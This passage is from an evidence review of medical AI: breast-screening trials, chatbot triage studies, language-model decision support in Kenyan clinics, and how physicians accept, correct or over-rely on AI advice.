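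Standardised images probably helped too. Breast screening normally uses four set views, and staff can repeat an unsatisfactory one. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 examinations, or 0.6%, compared with the 15% of Thai photographs that the model or the grader could not use. Those 342 women had the standard double reading, so a software failure added a few minutes to a radiologist's work and did not send a healthy woman to hospital. A single make of machine does not seem essential, since PRAIM used five.

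The case for local thresholds is stronger, because recalls fell when Kelly and colleagues changed only the system's threshold. The two successful studies, MASAI and PRAIM, both used thresholds set with suitable data. MASAI's team chose the cut-off for the top 1% using scores from its own screening population. Vara used earlier German data to set thresholds that were expected to tag 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM, the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%.

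Radiologists also made the final decision with CAD, so keeping human readers can't be the whole explanation. How the software involved them may matter more. CAD could distract radiologists with marks on any examination. In MASAI, the software showed marks on only about the riskiest 30% of examinations. In PRAIM, it showed an alert only when a radiologist was about to dismiss a highly suspicious image, which happened in 0.9% of examinations.

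In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. About 1% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Radiologists also rejected about half of the safety-net alerts they saw, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. If programmes leave the easy examinations to software, they will also need to check that radiologists stay good at the hard ones, since some doctors seem to have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopy.

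Fenton's and Lehman's teams also measured outcomes in ordinary screening, but by the time they found no benefit from CAD, it was already routine in the US. MASAI's safety check came early enough that researchers could have stopped the trial if detection had been too low.

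## Language models with real patients and in working clinics

Chatbots, like early CAD, came into wide use before there was good evidence about outcomes. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Language models outperformed physicians on written cases that supplied the relevant facts, but a person at home has to decide alone which facts are relevant.

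### When a written case becomes a conversation

Suppose a student gets a sudden, severe headache. A written case would include the sudden onset, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, but the student might type only that their head hurts. The model's reply has to include a question about how quickly the headache came on. The student then has to read an answer that may list migraine, meningitis and a bleed, and decide whether to go to hospital that night.

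If each of these three steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the student makes the right decision only 51% of the time, even if the model's medical knowledge is complete.

Language models sometimes answer confidently when part of a user's message is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models that had done well on the full versions. In about a quarter of the 200 answers, the model replied confidently without pointing out the gap, though the exact rate depended on who graded the answers.

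### The Oxford study

The University of Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process of using an LLM as a medical assistant, with 1,298 UK adults taking part. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might plausibly have.

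Participants read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient at home, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports the control group's figure for naming conditions.

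| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at deciding what to do. The second result matters more for safety, since patients who get to hospital in time can benefit even if they are wrong about the disease. The models chose the best course of action only 56% of the time when tested alone, so their 95% score for naming conditions overstates how much good advice the participants missed.

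### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Roughly 26 percentage points of the fall from 95% to about 34% therefore came from conversations in which the model didn't name a relevant condition. The other 34 or so came from participants leaving a condition the model had named out of their final answer.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

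The models named an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Written tests such as the one of o1 on emergency records can miss this problem by giving credit for any correct diagnosis in a list, but a patient has to know which one to act on.

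Exam questions and simulated patients, two common substitutes for human testing, also failed to predict the result. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions from MedQA while its users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, as in the simulations used to test MIRA, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

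### Would real illness or a newer model change the result?

The participants weren't ill. They worked from scripts and earned £2.25 each. Real patients can answer questions that a script doesn't cover and have more reason to be careful, but fear could make it harder for them to describe symptoms or take in advice. The control group had the same scripts and pay, so neither explains why chatbot users named fewer conditions. The percentages could still be quite different among people who are ill.

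The models are also old. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and unlike o1, none of the three reasoned step by step before answering. Newer models may well do better with users, but most of the improvement would have to come from better questions and clearer answers rather than more medical knowledge, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes assistants designed for this, including one that shows its clarifying questions in one column and its answers in another.

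Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better test scores will lead to better results for users. A similar randomised trial at China's Huazhong University of Science and Technology compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, as completed.

### How chatbots judge urgency

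In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). For each case, it had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The underlying model was GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode, according to the paper's supplement.

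The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It over-triaged cases that were safe to monitor at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by recommending a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

The 52% comes from two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate would be 17%. The chatbot seems to have had most trouble with patients who were getting worse but not yet in obvious danger. In the asthma case, it often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

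*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a separate test of three newer chatbots on respiratory questions. It graded 150 responses from each chatbot, including 50 to high-risk questions. The table compares these responses with ChatGPT Health's responses to the 30 cases that had a single correct answer.

| | Under-triage, all responses | Under-triage, most urgent cases | Over-triage, all responses |
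|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | 9.0% | 51.6% | 24.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate was 9% or 52%, depending on which patients were counted. The two studies used different questions, so the table can't show how much of the difference between ChatGPT Health and the others is due to the model.

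The format of the test also affects the rate. Ramaswamy's team required a single letter as the recommendation and told the chatbot not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results were:

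| How the researchers presented the case | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style, answered with a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style, answered freely | 50% |

Every free-form answer that counted as under-triage had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. The four-level scale had no same-day level, so that advice counted as 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-form answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report first, but the test allowed only one message, so there was no follow-up.

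These results make 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use, but they don't show that the chatbots are safe. Someone with a worsening asthma attack may not be able to wait for an appointment later in the day. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

Irrelevant details can change the advice too. In Ramaswamy's borderline cases, adding a comment from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of altered recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of these stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that strong models changed their advice after clinically unimportant changes to the patient's wording.

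A more worrying example involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case without test results, but in none of the 16 with normal blood test results. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The multiple-choice format can't explain the difference, because both sets of versions used it.

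### When the model changes

A hospital normally knows when it installs a new version of an image reader, but many language-model tools run on a company's servers, so the company can replace the model without any change at the hospital. Users of ChatGPT Health could not choose which model they got.

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* compared advice from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 with physicians' judgements for the same 37 emergency patients. The number of patients who got unsafe advice fell from 15 with version 3.5 to eight with version 4.0. The newer version gave the right advice for eight patients who had previously got unsafe advice, but its advice was newly unsafe for one patient and newly too cautious for another. A hospital that had recorded where version 3.5 went wrong would therefore have had an outdated assessment for ten of the 37 patients after switching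 to version 4.0.

That comparison is small and dates from 2023. In the 2026 urgency tests, ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5-mini, under-triaged 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma case that included no test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2, which recommended emergency care all 16 times. They used GPT-5.2 directly and not through ChatGPT Health, so other features of the product may have contributed to the difference.

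GPT-5.2 still did not handle every asthma case reliably. On a differently written asthma case, it recommended emergency care in only four of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. A hospital that retests a new model on only a few old failures could therefore gain false confidence in it.

### What a fluent answer leaves out

A chatbot's answer can leave out something important and still read as complete, unlike a laboratory report, where a doctor can see the blank left by a missing result. A patient is therefore unlikely to notice the chatbot's omission.

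The study of respiratory questions checked whether each answer to a high-risk question identified all the warning signs. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 44 of 50 answers (88%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 78% and Grok 4.1 in 68%. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough, in which average accuracy was 80% but the chatbots missed significant clinical information.

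A chatbot can also get the urgency right but leave out advice the patient needs. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three chatbots recognised every urgent case among patients being treated for cancer. For patients on chemotherapy alone, the chatbots' only errors were failures to recommend follow-up within 24 hours, for example for isolated diarrhoea. This is much less dangerous than missing an emergency, but a patient who hasn't been told to check back may wait too long if the symptom gets worse.

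*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that laypeople had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more complete, so longer answers are not an easy fix. The finding is tentative because only ten laypeople and five physicians took part, but it is consistent with the Oxford study, where participants were often shown the right condition and didn't use it.

### Conversations before an appointment

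It may be safer for patients to talk to the model first and then see a clinician, who can ask about anything the model missed. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried this with AMIE, the Google system previously tested with actors playing patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their clinicians received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

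The researchers checked each patient's record eight weeks later. The final diagnosis had been on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. Graders who did not know the source of each answer found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

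This result is much better than the Oxford study might suggest, but Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues scored AMIE's own list, while Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded after reading a model's answer. AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also led the conversation. It tracked what information was still missing and summarised the patient's account so that the patient could correct it.

The comparison with clinicians is less informative than it looks. The clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. AMIE could also have influenced the final diagnosis in the record, because those clinicians helped write the record.

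A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But with only 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3% or 4%. The physician corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, so the study didn't test what happens when a patient believes a wrong answer. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who had mental-health complaints, were known to be pregnant, or could take part only by mobile phone. Patients like these would be among the hardest to protect if the system were open to everyone.

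*Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use a chatbot or not before seeing one of 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 minutes without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with their doctor. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can save time in a busy clinic, though a shorter visit doesn't mean a better diagnosis.

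### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to review the officer's notes during a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The next version ran automatically and raised a red alert when something in the notes looked wrong or harmful.

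That study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not. The share of patients who reported that they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Penda also found that clinicians needed more than access to the tool, as they left fewer red alerts unresolved after managers began coaching them and tracking their responses.

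Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

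| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It could easily have missed a small benefit because treatment failure was rare in both groups.

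Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial, because Penda was already using it. That would make AI Consult's effect look smaller than in a clinic that had never used such a tool.

The tool did clearly improve the notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises this kind of improvement in its title. But AI Consult criticises notes, so it can lead an officer to write a fuller record without changing the treatment. The trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The error rates in the earlier study raise the same concern, because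 its reviewers also worked from the records.

The tool appears to have caused little harm. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to it, and experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and the language model cost about four US cents per patient. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 reviewed cases and ignored it in 232, so the trial measured the effect of offering the advice, which may be much smaller than the effect of following it.

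## What physicians do with AI advice

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial could reject AI Consult's advice, as users of most clinical AI can. Hospitals often treat this as a safeguard because they assume a physician will catch the tool's errors. This works only if physicians reject most of the wrong advice without also rejecting much of the correct advice.

### A model of joint accuracy

Suppose an AI tool is right in 90% of cases. The physician who uses it accepts 95% of its correct advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of correct advice accepted and *c* the share of wrong advice corrected, then

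joint accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

In 1,000 cases, this gives:

| AI accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Physician and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 89.5% |
| 70% | 665 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 78.5% |

A physician who scores 80% alone gains almost ten percentage points from the better tool. If distribution shift cuts the tool's accuracy to 70%, the same physician does worse with it than without it. The physician still corrects the same share of the tool's errors, but 180 errors per 1,000 cases get through instead of 60. The tool helps this physician only if its accuracy is above about 73%.

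The model assumes that the physician's habits stay the same as the tool gets worse. In practice, a physician who notices a run of errors may become more sceptical, which would raise *c* but lower *a*. The model also assumes that rejecting correct advice always produces a wrong answer and that all errors do equal harm. Finally, it assumes that the physician's own accuracy stays at 80%, but whatever makes the tool less accurate might affect the physician too.

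### Measured rates of accepting and correcting advice

Two experiments report enough detail to calculate these quantities. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI.

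| | Worked model | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Final answer right when the AI was right | 95% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| Final answer right when the AI was wrong | 40% | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| Physician and AI together | 89.5% | 82.6% | 91.3% |

The dermatology physicians had scored 70.8% without CORA, so it helped them considerably. But in both experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the physicians using it.

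Physicians and AI tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the low correction rates don't all reflect blind trust. Without AI, the dermatology physicians were right 73% of the time when CORA was right but only 52% of the time when it was wrong. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched a wrong AI diagnosis in 93 readings, but in 81 of those their diagnosis without AI was also wrong. Because of this overlap, a physician who is right 80% of the time overall will catch far fewer than 80% of a tool's errors.

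### Automation bias

In the other 12 lung readings, the pathologist had the right diagnosis without AI and the wrong one with it. The likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately provoked automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image was shown with a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

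| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The sequence resembles what happens when a tool works well for a while and then a distribution shift occurs.

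*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong AI advice still misleads trained physicians. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was roughly twice the overall difference.

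Neither experiment shows how often such harm occurs in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% or 50% of cases. Both compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. A study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure accuracy without advice, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that level.

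Wrong advice may mislead physicians whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). However, a widely used AI tool can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of hospitals.

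One trial with real patients, in which a chatbot interviewed people before they saw a specialist, showed less sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's report from those of specialists who did not. This is good evidence that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a serious error.

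### Explanations as a safeguard

Developers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping clinicians will spot faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians and written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these parts were irrelevant to the disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

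| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. Explanations also added little to accurate advice in another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*.

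Citations should be easier to check than heat maps, because a physician can read the source. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and these judgements strongly predicted what they did next.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
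| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was reasonable on average. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians found a supporting citation and on 66% of the other questions. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may also have judged its citations more generously.

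Fluent text has a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

### Trials of physicians with language models

In the best-known early trial, from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal references. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

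The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own. Of the 25 physicians with GPT-4, 16 had used such tools less than once a month or never. In a 2025 trial by Goh's team, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*.

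*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases to test whether changing how clinicians work with AI would improve their scores. A version of GPT-4 made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% if they saw it after giving their own, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

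The 75% came from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the AI's assessment, so their gain includes any benefit from looking at the case again. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

An AI asked for a second opinion may also be less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model was anchoring on what the clinician had written.

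The ALLIANCE trial shows how much a second look can matter. Researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with either their usual resources or Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for medical use in the EU. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported the trial in an August 2026 medRxiv preprint, which Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises.

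| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct, before using either | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The AI tool Prof. Valmed saved physicians time but didn't improve their accuracy, though without a control group it would have appeared to add 11 points. Automation bias can't fully explain this, because the tool alone also got only 33.3% of cases right, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), so a physician who followed it every time would have done no better. Physicians using it were 57% confident on average, well above their accuracy, and the researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance. The cases were all rare diseases from published reports, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists,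 so the tool might do better or worse on ordinary patients.

Some members of the same team had earlier found the opposite in medical students. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. They also spent longer on each case (505 seconds compared with 287). They may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, whereas physicians with Prof. Valmed took less than half as long as their colleagues.

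Fewer trials have taken place in working hospitals. In one, conducted in Swiss emergency rooms, a diagnostic support system had no measurable advantage over the usual process, according to the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*.

### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality, and its AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would have reached 0.88.

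The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when those predictions rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the two predictions as if they were independent. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's risk at 80%. If the estimates were independent, combining their odds of 4 to 1 would give 16 to 1, or a 94% risk. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow in the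 image, the risk is still about 80%.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who give the AI too little weight would only lose some of its benefit, while double counting can make them less accurate than they would be without AI. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest abnormalities have no definitive test.

It is also hard to predict who will benefit. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists in the same project. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained. Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more either. The team measured each radiologist's skill and gain on separate sets of patients, because a radiologist who does badly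 on some cases by bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. Using the same patients for both measurements would make less accurate radiologists appear to gain more.

The AI's errors mattered more than the radiologists' experience, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience helped radiologists resist planted errors, but that resistance is only part of the overall gain from using AI.

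### When clinicians ignore correct alerts

Alert fatigue, the opposite of automation bias, occurs when clinicians get so many false alerts that they start to ignore the true ones. Suppose a tool flags 80% of ill patients and staff act on 70% of its alerts, true or false. Then 56% of ill patients get a response. Now suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 90% of ill patients, but the extra false alarms lead staff to act on only half of the alerts. The share of ill patients who get a response then falls to 45%, even though the tool detects more of them.

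Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. But an override can be the right decision. If one alert in 20 is correct, a clinician should override the other 19. The Epic sepsis model produces 24 to 69 high scores for each case of sepsis that begins within four hours, so even perfect staff would dismiss nearly all of those scores.

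A high override rate is more worrying when the advice is good. In Kenya, most of AI Consult's red alerts were sound, but clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five. Agweyu and colleagues report that experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases they reviewed. The reason may be fatigue, but clinicians may also have disagreed with the advice or lacked the means to follow it.

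In a randomised trial at three German university hospitals, 13 departments used software that rated the appropriateness of imaging requests, and 13 did not. Few physicians changed a request the software had rated inappropriate, and some switched to a worse one, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*. AuntMinnie's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* reports that all the departments chose to stop using the software after the trial.

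### Loss of skill

Physicians who rely on a tool for long enough may become less able to correct it or to work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

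But the study was observational, and other things changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI. That was almost twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Patients were also not randomly assigned to have a colonoscopy without AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. AI usually raises detection, yet the detection rate with AI in the later period was only 25.3%, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed.

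Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out, and Handler describes the concern as reduced vigilance. A trial could separate these explanations from a change in patients by randomly assigning doctors to months with and without AI, then testing them all without it.

### Whether AI alone does better than AI with a physician

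In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argued in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians using AI on cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that people who try to correct a superior AI will usually make its results worse.

The model of joint accuracy shows how this could happen. A physician improves on the AI only by fixing more wrong answers than the correct answers they reject:

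(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × (1 − *a*)

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the physician accepts 95% of its correct advice, the physician must correct more than 45% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a physician who corrects every error must still accept about 98% of the correct advice to match the AI's accuracy.

The main evidence in the Medical Economics essay *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced accuracy when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health,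 and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

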